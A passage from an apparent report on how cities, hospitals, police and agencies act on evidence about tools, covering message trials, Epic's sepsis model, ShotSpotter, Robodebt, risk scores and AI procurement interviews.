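In the cases of CAD and the Swedish readers, it is hard to know what buyers had read and whether they believed it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied a setting outside AI where this is much clearer. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to public policy, to improve letters, emails and other messages to residents. In 73 randomised trials, the cities tested whether new wording or a new message made people more likely to do things like pay a fine or turn up for a police entrance exam.

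City staff helped to design the trials, lawyers and managers had already cleared the wording, and the consultants presented the results to the city. Under these conditions, institutions should be especially likely to act on evidence. DellaVigna and colleagues contacted every department two to six years later and found that cities had adopted the tested change after 27% of the trials.

| Trials | Share adopted |
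|---|---|
| Negative or no effect | 25% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 25% |
| Positive and significant effect | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Middle third of effects | 28% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| City had not sent the message before the trial | 12% |
| City already sent a version of the message | 67% |

DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that the strength of the evidence mattered surprisingly little, but their data are also consistent with a large effect. Each third contains only about 24 trials, so the true gap in adoption between the largest and smallest effects could be anything from slightly below zero to about 45 percentage points. That range includes the 36-point gap expected by the 118 people, mostly academics and staff of similar consultancies, whom the researchers had asked to predict the results.

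Existing messages fared far better than new ones. The forecasters expected a difference of 11 points, but the actual difference was 55. The gap stayed about as large when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city, and when they adjusted for the policy area and the seniority of the staff involved.

The published percentages also make it possible to work out how the strength of the evidence and the type of message combined:

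| | No significant improvement | Significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent the message | adopted 5 of 11 (45%) | adopted 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Message was new | adopted 5 of 29 (17%) | adopted 1 of 23 (4%) |

When cities tested changes to an existing message, they adopted nearly every change that clearly worked and fewer than half of the others. A gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. When the message was new, a good result did not make adoption more likely. Two of the new messages improved the outcome by more than 20 percentage points, and the cities dropped both. The overall figures of 25% and 30% don't show this difference because most of the trials involved new messages.

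### Organisational inertia

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to organisational inertia, the tendency of organisations to keep their existing routines because changing them takes time and attention. They divide adoption into two steps. The city must first decide to send a message at all, which requires staff, a budget and a place in the calendar, and then decide what the message says. If the city already sends a yearly letter about business taxes, the first step is done, and it can adopt the better wording by replacing one file with another.

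The details fit this account. When cities did not adopt a new message, they always sent nothing rather than a message with different wording. In six of the trials that tested several versions, the city adopted one, and in five of those six it chose the most effective version. Printing and postage do not seem to be the obstacle, because the gap was just as large for emails and other online messages, which cost almost nothing to send.

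Another possible explanation is that the messages cities already sent may have mattered more to them. Of the trials with existing messages, 43% concerned collecting money, compared with 17% of those with new ones. DellaVigna and colleagues reply that a city would hardly go to the trouble of setting up a new message for a trial unless it had high hopes for it. This is reasonable, but a manager may also agree to a one-off experiment, largely at somebody else's expense, without meaning to continue it.

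The researchers also asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages. Employees ranked having senior decision-makers make the messages a priority first, and stronger evidence and reminders last. We can learn little from their answers about how much evidence matters in general, because the researchers asked only about trials that had already produced good results, and an employee who has just seen a message work does not need more proof. But 45 officials from outside the trials gave similar answers.

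Evidence may also have had effects that the main figures don't include. Some cities used an idea from a trial in a different message or later ran their own trials. Cities were 26 percentage points more likely to do one of these things after a significant positive result, although this analysis depends on what staff happened to mention.

### Mayors who heard about the research

An experiment in Brazil had more encouraging results. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a national convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described trials in which such letters had increased payment, showed a template and handed out a summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

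Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. About 32% of municipalities in the control group were using tax reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10 percentage points, though the true effect could be anywhere from zero to 21. Municipal finance staff, who had less reason than the mayors to exaggerate, gave much the same answers.

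Hjort and colleagues listed other explanations. Some mayors may not have known that reminder letters existed, and the session may have led others to think more about tax collection. A recommendation from the same presenter, without any research, might have worked as well. The session made mayors' and officials' estimates of the letters' effect more accurate. This suggests that they took in the findings, but does not prove that the findings changed their decisions.

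The experiment also had no group of mayors who heard that the letters worked badly. It can show that favourable research helps a policy spread, but not that mayors would have responded differently to a weaker result. The trials in US cities had varied results, so they are the better test of whether the strength of the evidence matters, even though nobody randomly assigned those results.

In a separate experiment by Hjort and colleagues, 764 Brazilian officials read about studies of programmes for young children and gave up lottery tickets, worth about $36 on average, to learn a study's result. They changed their opinions more after large studies than after small ones, but not by nearly enough. One American study was 38 times the size of another and, on simple statistical assumptions, deserved 38 times as much weight relative to their earlier opinions, but officials gave it only about five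 times as much. If buyers of AI are similar, a test on 50 patients may impress them almost as much as a test on thousands.

The results from the two countries are closer than they look. About 68% of Brazilian municipalities would not have sent reminders without the session. It raised the share sending them by 10 points, so it persuaded about 15% of that group. In the US trials, cities kept 12% of the messages that were new to them. The measures differ, but in both countries good evidence led to something new in only a small minority of cases.

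DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data to see whether inertia mattered there too. They estimate that about 42% of attending mayors whose municipalities already sent a letter improved its wording in line with the research, compared with about 3% for other changes. Both figures are uncertain, and a model in which some mayors adopted the letter and the recommended wording as a package fits the data at least as well.

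### From letters to decision aids

The 27% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of tested AI tools that hospitals will adopt, because letters differ from decision aids. Adding a paragraph to a letter costs almost nothing, no supplier is trying to sell it, and an error in it won't kill anyone. A trial of a letter also measures the result the city cares about, such as how many people paid, whereas an AUROC is only indirectly related to patients' health.

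The difference between improving a routine and starting one probably does carry over to hospitals. Hospitals often try out AI with a grant and a few enthusiastic doctors. When the money runs out, the hospital has to find a budget, a person to maintain the software and time to train staff, just as a city has to find someone to send a new postcard. The hospital may drop the tool even if it performed well, and a researcher who looks only at which tools survived would find little connection with accuracy. A tool that comes with the hospital's record system requires much less of this work, which helps explain why bundling is so effective.

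The same reasoning suggests that hospitals should respond readily to evidence when they only have to replace a tool with a better version. But some health systems kept Epic's first sepsis model for years after the second came out, which doesn't fit this prediction well. Perhaps a new version requires more work than a new paragraph, since a hospital may have to choose new alarm thresholds and retrain its nurses.

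Inertia can also keep a poor tool in use despite evidence against it. By 2008, most American mammography clinics used CAD routinely, and stopping would have required somebody to raise the matter, persuade the radiologists and give up the fee. Much the same inertia can keep an institution from installing a new tool despite good evidence for it.

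## Deployed systems that were tested after they had spread

American mammography clinics kept using detection software for years after researchers found little benefit in it. Similarly, hundreds of hospitals switched on Epic's first sepsis model after its release in 2018, but for about three years people outside the company published very little about how well it worked.

In June 2021 a University of Michigan team published a test based on 38,455 stays at its own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital decides which score sets off an alert. With the alert set at 6, the results were:

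| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged some 22 new patients a day. Doctors had promptly given antibiotics to 660 of the 843 sepsis patients it correctly flagged, so an alert might have helped the other 183. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of those 183.

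The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83. Epic replied, according to MedCity News (2021), that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital has to do before using the model. If tuning means choosing a different alert score, this is a fair point about the number of alerts but not about the AUROC, which covers every possible alert score. Raising that score would also have made the model miss even more than the two-thirds of sepsis cases it already missed. The gap in AUROC comes at least partly from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the team accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objects that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes alone.

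Later tests mostly made the model look worse. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of this problem on 77,000 adult patients. The AUROC was 0.62 for scores given before patients met the definition of sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, for scores given before treatment began. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

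### What hospitals did about it

STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that some hospitals turned their sepsis alerts off and that doctors in others learned to ignore them. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 because nurses complained of too many, more than a year before its researchers published their test. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) shows why. In the weeks around the first COVID-19 cases, the number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35% while daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, so the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day went from 9% to 21%. The remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but nurses still had too many to deal with.

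After the pause, Michigan resumed live alerts from the first version before it installed the second in November 2024, according to the four-hospital-system test by Wong and colleagues. That was more than three years after its own researchers had published an AUROC of 0.63. One of those researchers, Karandeep Singh, chaired the committee that oversees such models at the hospital, so the hospital can't plausibly have been unaware of the test. This makes Michigan a better example than most of an institution that kept a tool despite knowing its accuracy was poor, though it may have judged that a weak alert was better than none.

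Harris Health in Houston switched on the first version of Epic's sepsis model in December 2022, eighteen months after the critical test and after Epic had released a replacement. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, followed 145,885 visits to its two emergency departments in 2023. The model set off an alert in 7,183 of them, and sepsis followed within six hours in 550, or 7.6%. It caught 14.7% of the cases that counted under this six-hour rule. Over the whole hospital stay, 31% of alerts were correct and the model caught 41% of cases, but half of those correct alerts came after sepsis had begun.

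Ostermayer and colleagues call the model only marginally better than random alerts, which is a little harsh. Random alerts in 4.9% of visits would have caught about 4.9% of cases, and the model caught roughly three times as many. But doctors had usually noticed the sepsis already, so the alerts were not much help. Harris Health had collected patient data for quality checks before the launch, but no published source shows whether anyone used the data to calculate these figures in time.

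### The redesigned model

Epic released the second version in 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that work on the new model began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan test appeared. The test may still have influenced the design. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients. Both changes addressed complaints from critics.

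The new version is clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But it still produces many false alarms, and staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours of an alert. It also doesn't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, which left out 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

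Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, ran the new version silently for 168 days in 2024 before considering whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that, at the setting that best balanced catching cases with avoiding false alarms, the model flagged 21% of 198,494 visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases. That comes to about 250 flagged patients a day across nine hospitals, about 29 of whom had sepsis.

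Hospitals have been slow to switch to the new version. In May 2025, Epic counted 125 organisations on the old version and 78 on the new one. By August, the new version had 95. If all 17 additional organisations had switched from the old version, about 108 would have remained on it, and at the same pace the last of them would switch in early 2027. These are the supplier's own counts, and an "organisation" may be one hospital or dozens.

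Mass General Brigham had to match each of the new version's inputs to its own records and then train the model on about 250,000 past visits. A small hospital without data staff might reasonably put off this work, even if it accepts that the new model is better.

### A hospital where the old model helped

A hospital that kept the first version could also cite some favourable evidence. In one before-and-after study, a sepsis patient's odds of dying in hospital fell by 44% after the hospital introduced alerts based on the model. This is weak evidence because the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if care doesn't improve.

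The evidence from MetroHealth in Cleveland is better. In a randomised trial published in 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues studied 598 emergency patients there whom the first version of the model had flagged. Doctors and a pharmacist saw the alerts for half of the patients, while the alerts for the other half stayed hidden. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients whose alerts were shown also spent slightly more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. MetroHealth kept using the first version until October 2023, when it switched to the second. In the same emergency department, the AUROC was 0.77 for the old version and 0.90 for the new one.

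The trial took place in a single hospital, and much of the benefit may have come from the pharmacist, who could speed up the antibiotics. But it shows that a model many researchers had dismissed could be worth keeping in the right setting. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports a similar result for another Epic score, which predicts patient deterioration. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey used the score to call an emergency team automatically, and mortality fell by 18%. That figure reflects the score and the team together, so a hospital that bought only the score should not expect the same reduction.

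### Crime predictions in Plainfield

Police departments rarely have in-house researchers, and outsiders often have to obtain the data before they can test a system. Geolitica, formerly PredPol, sold software that predicted where and when crimes would happen. Journalists found its predictions for 38 American cities on an unprotected server. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, gave them more than a day's worth of data on where its officers had been, which made a proper test possible.

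The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with reported crimes. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type in the right place during the right shift, a success rate below 0.5%. For burglary, the rate was 0.1%. The software made about 80 predictions a day, but the city studied never had more than 22 reported crimes of all kinds in one day, so most predictions had to be wrong.

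A low success rate does not prove that the software was useless. If the chance of a matching crime at a randomly chosen place were 0.1%, a success rate of 0.5% would be five times the chance rate. An officer would still have to visit 200 predicted places, on average, to be at the scene of one crime. Many crimes also go unreported, so some predictions counted as misses may have been correct.

Plainfield had already dropped the software, so the test had no effect on its contract. The city had paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that the city got rid of it because of how little it was used, saying, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." He also mentioned doubts about accuracy and said the money could have gone to a mentoring scheme for young people. Officers probably use a tool less if they think its predictions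 are poor, so accuracy may have contributed to the decision by reducing use, even though nobody had measured it.

Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who praised the software and described a robbery ten feet from a predicted spot. With about 80 predictions a day, a few crimes would be expected to happen that close to a predicted spot by chance. Other police departments that relied on the quotation could easily have tried to copy a success that the city's own records do not support.

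### Gunshot detection in Chicago and New York

ShotSpotter uses microphones on rooftops and street poles to pick up loud bangs. Software and human reviewers decide whether a bang was gunfire, and if they decide it was, the system alerts the police. Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract in August 2018. In December 2020, well before the contract ran out, the city extended it to August 2023.

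The critical findings came the following year. ABC7 Chicago's *ShotSpotter contract to end nearly 3 years after I-Team raised doubts* describes the station's analysis of 37,763 alerts, 86% of which led to no report of a crime. OPB's *Chicago will drop controversial ShotSpotter gunfire detection system Portland considered* (2024) reports that lawyers at the MacArthur Justice Center found the same percentage. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021) then reported that police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of the 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, or 9.1%. Police recorded no outcome for about 8,300 alerts. Excluding those alerts, the share is 10.9%.

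Neither figure is the share of alerts that were really gunfire, because somebody may fire a gun and leave before the police arrive, with no shell casing or witness left behind. Deborah Witzburg, then the deputy inspector general, said the study was "not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value". The company has claimed an accuracy of about 97%, but it counted an alert as correct unless the police reported a mistake. The true share is unknown but probably lies between these two figures.

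Chicago kept ShotSpotter for another three years. The contract was due to end in August 2023 but ran until February 2024, so the city must have extended it again after the inspector general's findings. Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned against ShotSpotter, became mayor in May 2023, and his office announced in February 2024 that the city would not renew the contract. The city still kept the system running until September (City of Chicago, 2024). Most of the city council voted for an ordinance that would have allowed the city to keep it longer, but Johnson vetoed it (Police Magazine, 2024).

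The evidence hardly changed between the last extension and the decision to stop, but the city had a new mayor. The inspector general's findings were therefore not enough by themselves to end the contract, though they may have helped Johnson win the argument. The city still sought a replacement gunshot detection system and received nine bids, but more than a year later it had not chosen one, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department*.

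New York's police have used ShotSpotter since 2014. They began tracking its results in 2015, and over nine years they could confirm 16.57% of its alerts. They still expanded the system and renewed the contract. In 2024 the New York City Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, reported in an audit that 8% to 20% of alerts were confirmed shootings, depending on the month. But the audit also found that ShotSpotter did very well by the standards in its contract.

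Both findings can be true. Suppose there are 10 shootings in a day and the system sends 100 alerts, 9 of which match a real shooting. It has detected 90% of the shootings, but 91% of its alerts are false. New York's contract set no penalty for false alerts, so the company had good reason to send one whenever it was in doubt. The police may also prefer this, because a missed shooting can leave a wounded victim without help, whereas a false alert takes up some of officers' time. In their reply, as summarised by Newsday, the police argued that responding to an alert deters crime even when officers find nothing.

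The auditors recommended a fuller evaluation before the ShotSpotter contract came up for renewal in December 2024. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* records the police reply that this was "not feasible". The comptroller, Brad Lander, later refused to register a renewal, relying on the city's procurement rules. His office's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* mentions the poor audit results, but the legal objection was that the extension ran past the three years originally planned.

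The New York case is strong evidence that an institution can know how well a tool performs and still keep it. It is weaker evidence that accuracy did not matter to the police, because they may have cared more about missed shootings than about false alerts.

Elsewhere, ShotSpotter kept spreading, from more than 100 cities in 2021 to more than 150 in early 2024. Kurrant's *Detroit City Council Extends ShotSpotter Contract Amid Cost and Privacy Debate* cites a company filing that lists 178, and the company had record revenue in 2025. All these counts come from the company, which may not have counted the same way each time. Still, there is no sign that four years of bad publicity shrank the market. Some cities did drop the system, including Atlanta and Houston, whose mayor called it a "gimmick" (The Washington Times, 2024).

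### Benefit fraud and debt in Michigan and Australia

The next two systems used simple rules, not machine learning, and they acted on their results as well as advising officials. From October 2013, software at Michigan's unemployment agency compared claims with employers' records and could find a person guilty of fraud without an official reviewing the case. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare payments with tax records and sent people bills.

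Both could produce wrong results by spreading income evenly over time. Suppose an Australian earned A$26,000 from January to June, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she received benefits for the 13 fortnights from July to December. The tax office has only the annual total, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, including those in which she earned nothing. If her benefit should fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid by A$400 a fortnight and owes A$5,200, when she owes nothing. A few minutes with a person whose income varied would have been enough to discover this error, without an external validation.

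Michigan's agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in the summer of 2015, a few months after claimants sued it in federal court. It measured the errors only afterwards. A first review of about 22,000 cases found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. A later, larger review found error rates of 85% for some 40,000 findings made by the software alone and 44% for about 22,600 in which an official was also involved. The difference suggests that human checks helped, although officials may have seen different kinds of cases. Even so, the 44% error rate shows that these checks were not a reliable safeguard.

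Early warnings had little effect in Australia. Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was unlawful. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal rejected debts based on averaging. The government continued the scheme and did not appeal against those decisions. An appeal would have led to a public ruling. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then, the scheme had raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

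A royal commission that reported in 2023 documented much of Robodebt's history, including what officials knew. Such evidence is rare. For most tools, a bad result found later shows only that the buyer could have discovered the problem, not that the buyer knew. The Robodebt documents show that some officials knew of the central problem before the launch. The error also brought in money until the government had to pay it back, so the agency had less reason to look for it than a hospital has to look for missed sepsis.

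### Risk scores in Kentucky's courts

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, but left the decision to them. Judges had to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. The scoring tool was typical of its kind. The version introduced in 2013 had an AUROC of about 0.65 in a later test, slightly higher than that of Epic's first sepsis model in Michigan.

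In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson used data on more than a million criminal cases to study the effects of Kentucky's 2011 law requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Judges sharply changed how they set bail at first, but the number of people released rose only slightly. Over the next few years, the judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants also increased a little. If judges had used the score to release safer defendants and hold riskier ones, releases could have risen without these increases.

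Alex Albright, in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommendation of release for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. Testing the score alone could not have revealed this disparity. A more accurate score might have changed little, since judges were free to ignore it and increasingly did. The state kept using risk scores, as the law required.

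### What ended the tools

The withdrawals had different immediate causes, and accuracy entered at different points:

| Tool and place | Immediate trigger | Part played by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epic alerts, University of Michigan, 2020 (a pause) | Nurses' complaints | Too many alerts, whether or not they were correct |
| Geolitica, Plainfield | Disuse and cost | Officers' doubts; the published test came later |
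| Automatic fraud findings, Michigan, 2015 | Lawsuit | Wrongly accused claimants sued; the state measured the error rate later |
| Robodebt, Australia, 2019 | Court case | The flawed calculation was the basis of the legal challenge |
| ShotSpotter, Chicago, 2024 | New mayor | Poor results, published three years earlier, supported his case |

No institution in these cases promptly ended its contract after a poor test result. Lawyers, claimants and a candidate for mayor took up the errors, and the institution stopped using the tool when one of them had the power to end its use. Press coverage alone did not end the use of any of these tools, although it probably helped in Chicago. Institutions can also find it more comfortable to cite cost than failure. Los Angeles police blamed the pandemic's effect on their budget when they gave up PredPol in 2020, a year after their inspector general had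 been unable to say whether the software worked.

But famous cases are a biased sample, because an agency that lets a disappointing contract lapse has no reason to announce it. Plainfield's decision became public only because journalists asked. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) documents 61 systems that governments in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had paused or cancelled. The reasons often overlapped, the researchers told The MJ, and in some cases officials had found the tool less useful than they expected.

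Some researchers look mainly for cases with public pressure. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) defines abandonment as a decision from above to stop using a harmful system, "usually due to calls from below". *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) supplements public incident records with a survey of people who build AI, because the records mostly cover systems that were already in use. This literature therefore probably overstates the importance of lawsuits and protests and understates that of quiet decisions based on poor performance, and it gives even less attention to tools that work well.

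Poor performance led fairly directly to at least two tools being dropped. San Antonio's police dropped ShotSpotter in 2017 after little more than a year, because it had led to only four arrests and cost several hundred thousand dollars. The same year, Illinois's child-protection agency stopped using software that scored children's risk of death or serious injury. The Chicago Tribune reported that the software had rated more than 4,000 children's risk at 90% or higher, yet had failed to flag some children who then died. The agency's director said the software wasn't predicting much.

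Both agencies could see the problem without an AUROC. Any police chief can weigh four arrests against the system's cost, and social workers could tell that thousands of children were not about to die. The first Epic model's failures were harder to see from a ward, because a patient who sets off a false alarm is often ill anyway and a missed case looks like any other case of sepsis.

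## Interviews and observation inside buying organisations

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. All seven cities used AI from outside suppliers, from chatbots to police technology, and five had no capacity to build their own. When one city bought an IT system, ten employees scored each bidder from 1 to 15 on criteria such as "Project plan" and "Qualifications of the project team", then met to choose three finalists, who would give live demonstrations.

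### Where accuracy could enter a city's purchase

A purchase usually starts with a request from a department. In one city, every employee must open a ticket with the IT office before buying software. In another, departments such as the police are autonomous enough to buy it without consulting IT. The usual IT review covered security, ease of use, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing systems, but not how often the tool was right about cases like the city's own. Reviewers did not typically ask about validity (whether a tool measures what it is supposed to measure) or whether the city's data differed from the data the vendor had built it on.

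Johnson and colleagues trace this to buyers' habit of assuming that the programmers got ordinary software right. The assumption is reasonable for a payroll program, which will pay people correctly if it follows the pay rules. But a risk score can run exactly as its programmers intended and still be wrong about a third of the people it scores.

The city then publishes a call for proposals listing its requirements, and vendors reply in writing. Vendors often gave no basic information about their AI unless the city asked. One team bought a chatbot without considering that it might give residents wrong answers, and a participant said inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Some cities have begun to add questions about testing to their forms.

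Cities that did ask vendors for performance figures had trouble judging them. A privacy manager said her department asks for figures such as R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for, but does not know what value would be good. No single threshold would work for every model. A model that forecasts calls to a city helpline might have an R-squared of 0.9 merely because weekdays are busier than weekends, so knowing the day of the week would predict calls nearly as well, while a model with an R-squared of 0.2 for how long families stay in a shelter might still beat the staff's own guesses. Vendors also tested their products on their own private data, so the city could not compare bidders' figures. Prices are much easier to compare, and four interviewees recalled turning down AI because it cost too much.

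The contract is the last step before use. Cities had to sign it before they could access a product behind a vendor's paywall, so they could properly evaluate the product locally only after agreeing to pay. The finalists' demonstrations are a poor substitute if the vendor chooses the examples. Once problems appeared in use, three employees regretted the terms they had negotiated. Another city had trouble reaching its vendor and discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

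Accuracy did influence some decisions. One IT director refused to buy from a vendor that called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary". Her city required an AI review before such purchases and gave her the authority to block them. She rejected the vendor because it withheld this information rather than because its model was inaccurate, but a city that consistently refuses such vendors will at least have performance figures for the systems it buys. Reviewers in other cities lacked this authority, and purchases went ahead although the vendors had not met the cities' standards. A different vendor volunteered the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city changed its rules to avoid flying them where they were inaccurate.

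### Purchases that skip the review

According to Johnson and colleagues, cities most often acquire AI without a competitive call for proposals. The routes they describe differ in what happens to any check on accuracy:

| Route | How the city gets the tool | Who might check its accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low price | An employee pays with a city purchasing card | Possibly only that employee |
| Free service or gift | An employee signs up online, or a company, foundation or university donates the tool | Possibly only the people who use it |
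| Piggybacking | The city adopts a contract that another government negotiated | Perhaps the first government |
| Software update | A supplier adds AI to a product the city already has | Nobody, unless the city notices and objects |

Cities set a price below which employees may buy what they like, which creates the low-price route. A procurement director explained that the threshold directs attention to the riskiest projects, using price as a proxy for risk. That proxy works well enough for furniture, but the price of an AI tool reflects the city's financial risk, which may have little to do with the harm to residents if the tool is wrong. New Orleans paid nothing for its predictive policing software, which the data company Palantir donated. One city in the study closes this gap by sending even gifts through its central review.

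A city that piggybacks on another city's contract gets some of the benefit of any thorough testing the first city did, although the two cities' residents may differ. But if the first city tested nothing, ten more cities can join the contract without adding any evidence, much as later buyers do in an information cascade.

Cities hardly make an adoption decision at all when AI arrives through a software update. Several employees struggled to switch off AI features that suppliers had built into software their cities depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom over discomfort with its AI notetaker, but few cities could give up their main office software so easily.

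Accuracy can matter just as much when a purchase skips the review. An employee who buys a cheap transcription service can compare the transcript with what people said at the meeting, and cancel if it is poor. A city that goes through the formal review gets no such trial before it signs. Skipping the review is more worrying when users cannot see a tool's mistakes, as with a score for the risk that a tenant will fall behind on rent.

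### What interviews in seven cities can establish

The claim that most AI arrives by these other routes rests on employees' accounts rather than a count of purchases, and employees may not know about every purchase. One IT leader said his city's technology office often learned of cheap purchases only after somebody had made them.

The seven cities are not a random sample either. The researchers began with contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in three more, and large cities are overrepresented. Even a random sample of seven would give only a rough estimate of how common a practice is. Three of the seven (43%) had set up a separate AI review, but with so few cities the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 82%.

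The interviews are much better evidence of how a purchase can avoid scrutiny. An employee can explain which rule let a tool skip review and who would otherwise have reviewed it, and the researchers checked the cost thresholds against each city's procurement handbook. One well-documented case is also enough to refute a universal claim, such as that cities never turn down a vendor over missing performance data. Explanations of motive are less reliable, because people may remember a purchase as more careful than it was, or blame the vendor for a question they forgot to ask.

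### Managers who examined accuracy closely

Researchers who watch a decision as it happens depend less on participants' memories. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed 23 managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital for 11 months in 2019, sitting in on 31 meetings about AI tools and conducting 22 interviews. Most of the managers were also practising radiologists, and they examined accuracy far more closely than the city employees could.

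The managers were interested in five tools, in large part because of their high published accuracy. They then ran pilots on the hospital's own images, and all five disappointed them. The brain tumour tool, for instance, included half the scalp in its outline of one tumour and left out important parts of the tumour.

While looking for an explanation, the managers began to doubt the reference labels, which are the answers researchers treat as correct when they score a tool. For many scans, the only answer is another radiologist's opinion. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors at 10% to 20% of cases, and errors in the labels can badly distort a comparison between tools.

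Suppose radiologists label 1,000 scans as normal or abnormal and get 100 wrong. Tool A classifies 950 scans correctly, and its mistakes are independent of the radiologists'. It matches 855 of the 900 correct labels and 5 of the 100 wrong ones, so its accuracy measured against those labels is 86%. Tool B was trained on labels from similar radiologists and repeats many of their mistakes. It matches 860 of the correct labels and 80 of the wrong ones, so a buyer who trusted the published figures would choose it for its 94% score, although it classifies only 880 scans correctly.

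| Tool | Published score | Reference labels behind the score | After the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists' readings | Went forward |
| Brain tumour outlines, from MRI | 0.79 to 0.91 | Outlines by one of four experts, which a neuroradiologist revised | Went forward |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists' diagnoses | Went forward |
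| Breast cancer, from mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Unclear |
| Breast cancer, from ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Unclear |

The brain tumour scores measure how closely the tool's outlines match the experts'. The others are AUROCs or similar measures.

Doubtful labels are a better explanation for the first three tools than for the two breast cancer tools, whose published scores rested largely on biopsies. The hospital's pilots of those two tools relied on one radiologist's judgement in most cases. When a pilot has weaker reference labels than the published test, a disappointing result may be due to the labels as much as to the tool. One manager said it takes at least a year to find out whether a scan that seemed clear had missed a cancer.

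Three tools went forward despite poor pilots, and the managers' reasons depended on the task. They thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that even a flawed tool would improve on it. The chest tool would only move urgent X-rays up the queue, so they could tolerate false alarms as long as it did not miss urgent cases. The ultrasound tool, by contrast, required doctors to draw a box around each suspicious area, which took extra time for an uncertain benefit. Accuracy mattered in these decisions through its consequences, as the term B(a) in the value model would suggest.

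Authority also influenced decisions. One manager said that the department chair had already approved the chest tool and that "as long as it's efficient, there's no questioning it". Going forward with a tool meant exploring it further and possibly using it, which is less of a commitment than signing a contract. The ultrasound tool came from a commercial vendor, but the others came from research groups or were open-source, which probably made them easier to try than the products that cities had to pay for first.

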